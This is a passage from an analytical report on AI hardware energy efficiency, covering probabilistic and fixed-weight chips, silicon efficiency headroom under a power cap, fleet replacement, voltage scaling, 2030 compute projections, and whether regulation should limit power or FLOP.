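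The strongest system-level result comes from ordinary silicon. *Programmable Probabilistic Computer with 1,000,000 p-bits* (Aadit, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a machine with a million p-bits built from 18 field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose circuits users can reconfigure. The machine makes 10¹² updates a second and uses 3.6 to 5.1 times less energy than a GPU. It saves energy mainly by moving less data, because it keeps every weight beside the circuit that needs it and sends only single bits between chips. Natural noise does not contribute to the saving. The tests used spin glasses, physics problems with many conflicting magnetic interactions, so the result does not carry over directly to language models.

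Extropic, an American startup, makes p-bits from analog circuits that exploit thermal noise. Its X0 test chip behaved largely as the company's noise models predicted, but Extropic (2025) describes the chip as too small to be commercially useful. Extropic promises early access in 2027 to Z1, a card with more than 4 million p-bits (*Thermodynamic Hardware*).

Extropic's energy claims rest on modeling. Extropic (2026) cites its own papers as showing that a "Z1-like chip" would be several orders of magnitude more efficient than a GPU. *Thermalizing Stochastic Programs* (2026) reports simulated energy use between one ten-thousandth and one millionth of a GPU's for some tasks. According to the blog of MindStudio, a software company, a helper chip does most of the processing and uses most of the energy in Extropic's current system. If so, efficiency gains in the rest of the system could cut its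 total energy use by less than half.

Normal Computing, another startup, has a working chip called CN101. ARIA, the British agency that funds the project, describes a successful first test in August 2025 in *Developing a world-first thermodynamic computing chip* (2026). The article mentions a 1,000-fold efficiency gain, but this is a target on the company's roadmap, and the article gives no energy measurements. ARIA also lists unanswered questions, including whether the signals stay useful as the chips get larger.

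*Training thermodynamic computers by gradient descent* (2025) estimates that recognizing a handwritten digit would take about 5 × 10¹² kT on a digital chip and about 10⁵ kT on a thermodynamic computer, more than 10 million times less energy. But 10⁵ kT is only 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules, about as much as two conventional logic signals use. Such estimates can leave out the energy needed to send the answer to an ordinary computer, which in this case would be more than the entire calculation uses.

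A faster source of randomness would improve language models very little. *From Independent to Correlated Diffusion* (2026) considers a hybrid in which a probabilistic chip does the sampling and a GPU does the rest. In its tests, an A100 generated a trillion random numbers a second at 280 watts, or 280 picojoules each. A model with 8 billion weights needs one random choice per token, but the arithmetic for that token takes about 8.3 millijoules on an H100, some 30 million times the energy the A100 used per random number. To save much energy, probabilistic chips would have to replace the neural network itself, and developers would have to train different kinds of models for them.

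### Chips with fixed weights

The startup Taalas builds one model's weights permanently into a chip. The circuits are conventional CMOS, so the silicon ceiling still applies, but the chip never fetches weights from HBM. The company's first chip runs Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights. Taalas claims, based on its own tests, that the chip generates about 17,000 tokens per second for a single user with a tenth of the power of existing systems.

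The earlier energy figures for an 8-billion-weight model on an H100 show how much this could save. The table removes the energy of reading weights and leaves everything else unchanged:

| Use | Energy per token, H100 | Without reading weights | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| One user, no context | 1,503 mJ | 8.3 mJ | 180× |
| 256 users, no context | 14.2 mJ | 8.3 mJ | 1.7× |
| 256 users, 1,000 tokens of context each | 26.4 mJ | 20.5 mJ | 1.3× |

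Fixed weights therefore save the most energy where a conventional system cannot batch requests, as in very fast service for a few users. Much of this advantage disappears in a busy data center. Fixed circuits can also save some energy because multiplying by a constant takes fewer gates than multiplying by an arbitrary number.

An operator who wants a new model has to buy new chips, although Taalas says it can turn a model into hardware in two months. Large models also need many chips. At 8 billion weights per chip, DeepSeek V4 Pro would need about 200, and most of them would sit nearly idle at any moment because the model uses only 3% of its weights for each token.

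### Prospects within ten years

One reason to expect some of these devices to matter by the mid-2030s is that Vaire, Extropic and Taalas all use standard silicon processes, so they need no new kind of factory. AI Infra Summit's *Vaire Computing*, a company profile, claims a path to production chips "this decade". Quanta Magazine (2025) explains that AI suits slow reversible chips because the work can be split among many processors. Thornton also sees repetitive arithmetic in accelerators as a natural use. Extropic (2026) has announced a letter of intent for up to $75 million in funding from the US Department of Commerce, and ARIA has put a further £50 million into a program that includes a laboratory for testing new AI hardware.

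The case against starts with how little anyone has measured:

| Approach | Complete system, measured | Small chip or circuit, measured | Simulated or estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible CMOS | None | 29–44% less energy | Up to 5,000× less |
| Analog in memory | None | 9.8 × 10¹² 8-bit operations per joule | Over 100× better than a 2020 GPU |
| Photonic | About level with an A100 | – | – |
| Superconducting | None | – | Million-fold before refrigeration, for one bit |
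| Probabilistic | 3.6–5.1× less than a GPU, on physics problems | Working chips, no energy figures | 10⁴ to 10⁷ times less |
| Fixed weights | Company claim of 10× less power | – | 1.3–180× less, depending on use |

Aatmesh Shrivastava, an engineer at Northeastern University, told Science News that adiabatic technology will take a long time to become mainstream. Thornton found few automated tools for designing adiabatic circuits, so engineers still lay out most of these circuits by hand. TechRadar's *More like a pendulum than a hammer* expresses doubt that a 30% saving will persuade large data-center companies to invest.

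Conventional chips will keep improving in the meantime. Suppose a device has a tenfold advantage today and reaches production in six years. If ordinary chips gain 27% a year, they will be 4.2 times as efficient by then, and the device's advantage will have shrunk to 2.4-fold. At TSMC's slower rate of 15%, the advantage will be 4.3-fold. New devices must also compete with specialized digital chips. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) claims that the company's first custom chip serves more AI work per unit of power than existing hardware.

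There is more reason to doubt photonic and superconducting arithmetic, where conversion and refrigeration use up most of the gain. Fixed-weight chips are the most likely to matter soon because they need no new physics, but mainly for fast service from models that operators expect to keep for a year or more. Reversible logic could plausibly cut the energy used for arithmetic severalfold by the mid-2030s if its resonators improve as much as the simulations suggest. In a data center where arithmetic takes 30% of the energy, even a fivefold reduction in that energy would raise total output by only about a third.

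## How many years of growth efficiency could supply under fixed power

If the power supply stopped growing, more efficient silicon chips could keep AI computation growing for roughly 10 to 20 years at the rate that leading chips' efficiency has recently improved. That growth would be slow by the industry's standards, since the largest training runs have lately grown as much in three years as efficiency gains would allow in fourteen.

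### Years to the ceiling

If efficiency grows by a fraction g each year, it reaches a ceiling H times its present level after

years = ln(H) ÷ ln(1 + g)

Ho and colleagues' model puts the silicon ceiling for 16-bit arithmetic at about 130 times the efficiency of NVIDIA's B200, or 26 to 650 times within one standard deviation. At 40% growth a year, efficiency would reach the middle estimate in 14.5 years (4.87 ÷ 0.336). The last two rows of the table show how soon the same headroom would run out at the recent growth rates of chip sales and frontier training (the training of the largest models of the day).

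| Growth per year | Basis | 26× | 130× | 650× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | TSMC's manufacturing processes alone | 23 years | 35 years | 46 years |
| 31% | NVIDIA's A100 to B200 | 12 years | 18 years | 24 years |
| 40% | Leading AI chips | 10 years | 14 years | 19 years |
| 55% | Top NVIDIA GPUs since 2007, with matrix units | 7 years | 11 years | 15 years |
| 2.5-fold | Computing power of AI chips sold | 4 years | 5 years | 7 years |
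| 5-fold | Frontier training | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years |

Headroom lasts longer when efficiency improves more slowly, so lasting longer is not an advantage in itself. If efficiency improves by 15% a year, 130-fold headroom lasts 35 years, but computation only quadruples in the first ten. At 40% a year, computation grows 29-fold in the same ten years.

*Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper that the American electricity research institute EPRI prepared with Epoch AI, makes the same calculation from the low end of Ho and colleagues' range. A 50-fold improvement would take 10 years if efficiency grew 50% a year and 15 years if it grew 30%. EPRI concludes that the limit will not matter before 2030, but warns that progress could slow well before it stops, as the trend in Koomey's law slowed after 2000.

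If growth slowed gradually, starting at 40% a year and falling in proportion to the number of doublings left before the 130-fold ceiling, efficiency would rise 11-fold in ten years, instead of 29-fold at a constant 40%. That would complete half of the seven doublings, and the remaining half would take far longer.

The useful headroom may also be smaller than 26-fold. If wire capacitance and voltage only follow the industry roadmap, the 4-bit ceiling is about 12 times Rubin's efficiency, or seven years of growth at 40% a year. If the energy for reading main memory doesn't improve at all, training work per joule can rise about 22-fold, or nine years of growth. FP16 efficiency has not improved since 2024, so forecasting growth for 16-bit arithmetic also requires assuming that chip designers will return to a format they have recently neglected.

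### How efficiency compares with recent growth

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown in sales, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips.

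Most of this growth came from using more power. EPRI divides the growth of training computation by the growth in the length of training runs and in chip efficiency to find the growth in power:

4 ÷ (1.26 × 1.4) = 2.27-fold a year

With power fixed, only the two factors in brackets would remain, and training computation would grow 1.76-fold a year. That rate would be hard to sustain, because runs cannot keep getting longer. Many already exceed 100 days, and EPRI expects their length to grow by only 10–20% a year. Epoch AI considers runs of more than a year unlikely, since a developer who waits that long misses better training methods. Going from 100 days to a year would give a one-time 3.7-fold increase in computation.

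A developer could also move power from other uses to its largest training run. According to Epoch AI, training, experiments and inference (running finished models) each take roughly a third of AI power. Putting all of it into training would leave none for customers and would triple the power available for training, enough for about eight months of growth at the fivefold rate.

### Replacing old chips

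Under fixed power, every new chip has to take the place of an old one, so the average chip matters more than the newest. If operators replace an equal share of their power capacity each year, chips last five years and efficiency grows 40% a year, the fleet's average efficiency relative to the newest chip is

(1 − 1.4⁻⁵) ÷ (5 × ln 1.4) ≈ 0.48

| Chip life | Share replaced each year | Average efficiency (newest chip = 1) | Lag behind the newest chip |
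|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 33% | 0.63 | 1.4 years |
| 5 years | 20% | 0.48 | 2.2 years |
| 8 years | 13% | 0.35 | 3.2 years |

Because the lag stays constant, the fleet also improves by 40% a year once replacement settles into this pattern. Shortening chip lives from five years to three raises total computation by a one-time 30%, but operators then have to replace 1.67 times as much capacity every year.

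The years just after a cap would look quite different, because today's fleet is young. If power has been doubling every year and chips last five years, more than half the fleet's power goes to chips less than a year old, and only 3% goes to chips due for replacement in the coming year. Were power growth to stop suddenly and operators to keep every chip for its full five years, total computation would rise as follows:

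| Years after the cap | Fleet replaced | Total computation | With 40% growth every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 1.05× | 1.4× |
| 2 | 10% | 1.2× | 2.0× |
| 3 | 23% | 1.5× | 2.7× |
| 4 | 48% | 2.5× | 3.8× |
| 5 | 100% | 5.4× | 5.4× |

Efficiency growth would therefore arrive late unless operators retired working chips early. That decision depends partly on how long chips stay useful, which is disputed. Fortune (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies spread the cost of AI hardware over five or six years, and cites a critic who thinks its economic life is much shorter. Kshirsagar, in *Lifespan of AI Chips*, puts it at one to three years, based partly on an unnamed Google engineer's estimate that heavily used GPUs wear out within three years.

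Evidence from chips in use suggests longer lifespans. Goedecke, a blogger, notes that Google has claimed to run eight-year-old TPUs at full use, and that the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired an A100 server. These are companies' own statements, but they are hard to reconcile with chips wearing out in three years. Epoch AI found that recent chip designs stayed in use for frontier training for a median of 3.9 years after release. That figure covers only five designs, and a chip bought two years after its design was released would have had about two years of frontier training use.

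A power cap would shorten chips' economic lives even if they physically lasted much longer. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025), also by Kshirsagar, explains that a data center short of power earns more by replacing an old chip with a new one once the gap in performance per watt is wide enough. Kshirsagar adds that rental prices for older chips had fallen to little more than their running costs. Electricity cannot be the main part of those costs, because an H100 rented for $2.10 an hour in December 2025, and the 1.5 kilowatts it needs would cost 15 cents an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The stronger reason to retire an old chip is that a new one could do more with the same power, 5.4 times as much after five years of 40% annual growth in performance per watt.

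The incentive to replace older chips would vary with the work. A B200 does only 1.6 times as many dense FP16 operations per joule as an H100, so a developer training in 16 bits might keep the older chips for a while. For serving agents, the measured gain between the same two generations is 15-fold or more, so operators would have good reason to replace their H100s at once.

### Running more chips at lower voltage

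An operator with plenty of chips and little power can also slow the chips down. The switching power of a chip is proportional to V²f, where V is the supply voltage and f the clock frequency. *GreenLLM* (2025) uses the common approximation that frequency rises in proportion to voltage, which makes power proportional to V³. Lowering the voltage by 20% then has these effects:

speed of each chip: 0.8

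power of each chip: 0.8³ = 0.512

chips that the same power can run: 1 ÷ 0.512 = 1.95

total computation: 1.95 × 0.8 = 1.56

The operator gets 56% more computation but needs almost twice as many chips. Ostrovsky points out that energy costs little compared with AI hardware, so operators today have more reason to run each chip fast. A power cap would change this balance, because operators could no longer buy more at the going price.

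Measurements fit the idealized case fairly well down to a certain power level. *The Joule Point* (2026) tested 20 models on four types of GPU and found that large GPUs used the least energy per request when limited to 43–46% of their rated power. Energy per request fell by a quarter to a third, and each request took about 1.2 times as long. At the same total power, those savings would allow 1.3 to 1.5 times as much work on 1.6 to 1.8 times as many GPUs. For the same slowdown, the V³ rule predicts 1.44 times as much work on 1.73 times as many chips.

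Slowing the chips beyond a certain point raises the energy per request, because they draw background power, including memory power and leakage, for longer. *GreenLLM* found that an A100 reading prompts used the least energy at about 1 GHz, around 70% of its top clock speed. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) found in tests on Blackwell GPUs that the best power limit also depends on the workload. For a single user, lowering the limit from 400 to 300 watts cut speed by a factor of 3.1 and raised energy per token 2.5-fold. With four requests arriving each second, the same change cut energy per token by 4%.

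The larger obstacle is the equipment around each GPU. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) finds that a cluster with a fixed power budget does more in total when its operator installs more GPUs and runs each below its maximum. But every rack also has processors, fans and network cards whose power stays about the same. Epoch AI's breakdown of data center power has 0.74 watts of other computing equipment for each watt used by the GPUs. If that amount per GPU stays fixed and cooling scales with the total, the number of GPUs that the same facility can power rises by a factor of

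(1 + 0.74) ÷ (0.512 + 0.74) = 1.39

and total computation rises by only 1.39 × 0.8, or 1.11-fold. Under these assumptions the gain peaks at 13%, with chips running 28% slower and 57% more of them. An operator would need servers with fewer supporting parts per GPU to get much closer to the idealized 56%.

Gains from lowering the voltage also use up part of this headroom, because Ho and colleagues' ceiling already assumes supply voltages as low as 0.1 to 0.6 volts. An operator who gets 1.56 times the computation this way has 83-fold headroom left instead of 130-fold, and has used up 1.3 years of 40% annual growth.

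A forecast's starting efficiency, growth rate and ceiling should also treat number formats consistently. The B200's 130-fold headroom is for 16-bit arithmetic throughout. A forecast that includes the move to four bits should start from Rubin's FP4 efficiency, which has 240-fold headroom, or 16 years of growth at 40% a year. A growth rate that includes format changes, such as the 72% a year that Zheng and colleagues found at each chip's lowest precision, cannot be combined with a ceiling for a single format.

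### What could change the growth rate

AI itself could speed up chip design. Forethought describes a feedback loop in which AI takes over the research now done at companies such as NVIDIA, TSMC and the chip-equipment maker ASML, and the better chips that result run more AI. If this doubled the pace, so that efficiency improved in one year as much as it now does in two, growth would be 96% a year and the same 130-fold headroom would last about seven years. With five-year chip lives, the average chip would also fall further behind, to 29% of the newest chip's efficiency.

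Past progress gives this possibility some support, since most of the thousandfold gain that Dally analyzed came from design. But Dally thinks the largest design gains are nearly used up, so AI would have to find new ones. New designs would still have to be manufactured, and TSMC's A16 process has already been delayed by a year. Under a worldwide power cap, the AI doing the research would also have to run on a fixed supply of power.

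Stronger demand for efficiency is a more ordinary reason to expect faster progress. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens grows about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to produce them grows 3.4-fold. It expects a shortage to raise prices and push companies to serve models more efficiently. The demand figure is uncertain because it mixes tokens from large and small models. Under a power cap, buyers would also pay more for chips that favor efficiency over speed. Rubin's lower power setting already offers up to 28% more computation per watt than its higher one.

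A cap could equally slow progress by shrinking the market for chips. In the fleet described above, chips bought during the last year of growth use 52% of all power. If chips last five years, replacements under a cap would average 20% of the fleet's power each year, so manufacturers' sales, measured in watts, would fall by about 60%. Sales would nearly stop in the first year unless operators retired chips early. Higher prices per chip could make up some of the loss, but a drop that large would threaten funding for the research that produces the efficiency gains. A limit on only one country or company would have much less effect, since other buyers would keep paying for new designs.

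A chip shortage would also slow growth. Operators who cannot get enough new chips keep their old ones and run all their chips at full speed, so they lose the efficiency gains from replacing old chips and from running chips at lower voltage.

Data centers can also improve in ways that don't depend on the chip, but EPRI's figures show how limited these gains are:

| Source | Largest possible gain | Reason for the limit |
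|---|---|---|
| Cooling and power distribution | 1.1–1.25× | Overhead cannot fall below zero |
| Other server and network equipment | 2× | It uses about as much power as the chips |
| Fraction of peak speed achieved in training | 2.5× | Large runs already reach 30–40% |

Together they would give about a sixfold gain, equal to five years of chip improvement at 40% a year, but only if operators eliminated every loss. EPRI found no clear upward trend in the fraction of peak speed achieved, partly because larger clusters are harder to keep busy.

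The long-run rate of efficiency growth seems more likely to fall below 40% a year than to stay above it, unless AI changes how companies design chips. Efficiency within a single number format has grown a little under 30% a year, manufacturing offers at most about half of that, and a cap on power would reduce chipmakers' income. At 27% a year, the 130-fold headroom would last 20 years, and efficiency would grow 11-fold in the first ten.

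### Published projections for 2030

The main projections assume that power will keep growing, and ask how much AI developers will need. In 2024, Epoch AI projected that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would be feasible by 2030, about 5,000 times the size of Meta's run for Llama 3.1. It expected power to grow much less than computation:

4 (more efficient chips) × 2 (FP8 instead of FP16) × 3 (longer runs) = 24

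Dividing 5,000 by 24 gives about 200 times the 27 megawatts that Meta used, or roughly 6 gigawatts. According to their datasheets, Rubin does 6.9 times as many FP8 operations per joule as the H100 does in FP16, so most of the eightfold gain in chip efficiency forecast for 2030 had arrived by 2026.

Pilz and colleagues instead extrapolate the growth of AI supercomputers. They project that by June 2030 a leading system will have two million chips, cost $200 billion in hardware and need 9 gigawatts of power. It would perform 2 × 10²² FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, or 2.2 × 10¹² FLOP/J for the whole facility. NVIDIA already lists 1.6 × 10¹² FLOP/J for a Rubin site, so reaching the projected efficiency would take only 9% growth a year from 2026, although NVIDIA's figure depends on GPUs drawing less than their maximum power.

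EPRI's forecast combines ranges for all three factors. Its lower rate of efficiency growth, 33% a year, is the average of the historical estimates of 26% and 40%. Its higher rate, 52%, also includes a doubling of efficiency over five years from 8-bit training.

| Projection | Efficiency growth assumed | Largest training run or system in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 28% a year, plus a doubling from FP8 | 6 GW |
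| Pilz and colleagues, 2025 | 34% a year | 9 GW |
| EPRI, 2025 | 33–52% a year | 4–16 GW |
| Ostrovsky, 2026 | Not given | 10 GW |

Epoch AI researchers contributed to all four, so the agreement among the four is weaker evidence than it looks. Expectations for total power have also risen quickly. EPRI wrote in August 2025 that US AI data centers could exceed 50 gigawatts by 2030, and Ostrovsky wrote less than a year later that they could reach 100 gigawatts.

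The largest training run EPRI describes used about 150 megawatts in 2025. If power stayed at that level, the largest run in 2030 would be 27 to 107 times smaller than EPRI forecasts. Efficiency growing at 40% a year would need another 10 to 14 years to make up the difference.

EPRI also warns against treating its three factors as independent. A breakthrough in efficiency might not reduce power use at all, because developers could use it to train larger models. This is likely where power is the limiting factor, and every gain in efficiency then becomes a gain in computation.

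### Limits in megawatts and limits in FLOP

A government that wanted to restrict AI could limit either the power of data centers or the computation used for training, but efficiency growth would increase the computation possible under a power limit. At NVIDIA's listed figure for a Rubin site, a limit of 100 megawatts allows 1.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% of that peak, a 100-day run performs 5.5 × 10²⁶ operations, more than the 4 × 10²⁶ that EPRI gives for xAI's Grok 3. After ten more years of 40% annual growth in efficiency, a run of the same length at the same power could perform 1.6 × 10²⁸. To hold computation constant, the government would have to lower the power limit by 29% every year.

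| Activity | Power limit on each site | FLOP limit on each training run |
|---|---|---|
| Installing more efficient chips | Allows more computation | Makes the permitted run cheaper |
| Training for longer | Unrestricted | Restricted |
| Splitting a run among sites | Unrestricted | Restricted |
| Doing many separate runs | Restricted | Unrestricted |
| Serving more users | Restricted | Unrestricted |
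| Finding better algorithms | Unrestricted | Unrestricted |

Developers could realistically get around a power limit on each site by splitting a training run across several. EPRI reports that developers have synchronized training across data centers 15 to 50 miles apart, and Epoch AI has outlined a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites. To prevent this, a power limit would have to apply to a company's sites combined. A limit on the energy used per run, in megawatt-hours, would also restrict developers who train for longer.

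Laws have used FLOP thresholds to trigger extra duties, but not to cap computation. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and on computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second.

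As efficiency improves, a fixed FLOP threshold covers smaller and smaller facilities, which are harder to find. The order set its threshold for clusters at 10²⁰ FLOP/s. At the efficiency of xAI's Colossus in 2025, reaching that speed in 16-bit arithmetic took about 150 megawatts. A Rubin site needs 63 megawatts, and ten more years of 40% annual efficiency growth would bring the figure down to about 2. The order counted integer and floating-point operations alike and named no format, so FP4 speed could count too. By that measure, a Rubin cluster would pass the threshold with about 2,900 GPUs and 7 megawatts.

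The choice of unit also changes which arithmetic developers prefer. Under a power limit, 4-bit training is attractive because it takes less energy per operation. Developers would do better with 16-bit arithmetic if the limit were on FLOP and counted every operation equally, because each 16-bit operation contributes more to training.

Power is easier to observe than computation. Utilities meter it, and cooling equipment is visible in satellite images, whereas checking a FLOP limit requires access to a developer's records or chips. Grid meters alone are not enough, because companies short of grid connections have started generating electricity on site, according to Ostrovsky. FLOP is the better unit for a lasting limit on the size of training runs, because a FLOP limit allows the same amount of computation even as chips improve. A power limit is better suited to slowing the growth of total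 AI computation, including the serving of models, though that total could still grow each year at about the rate efficiency improves.
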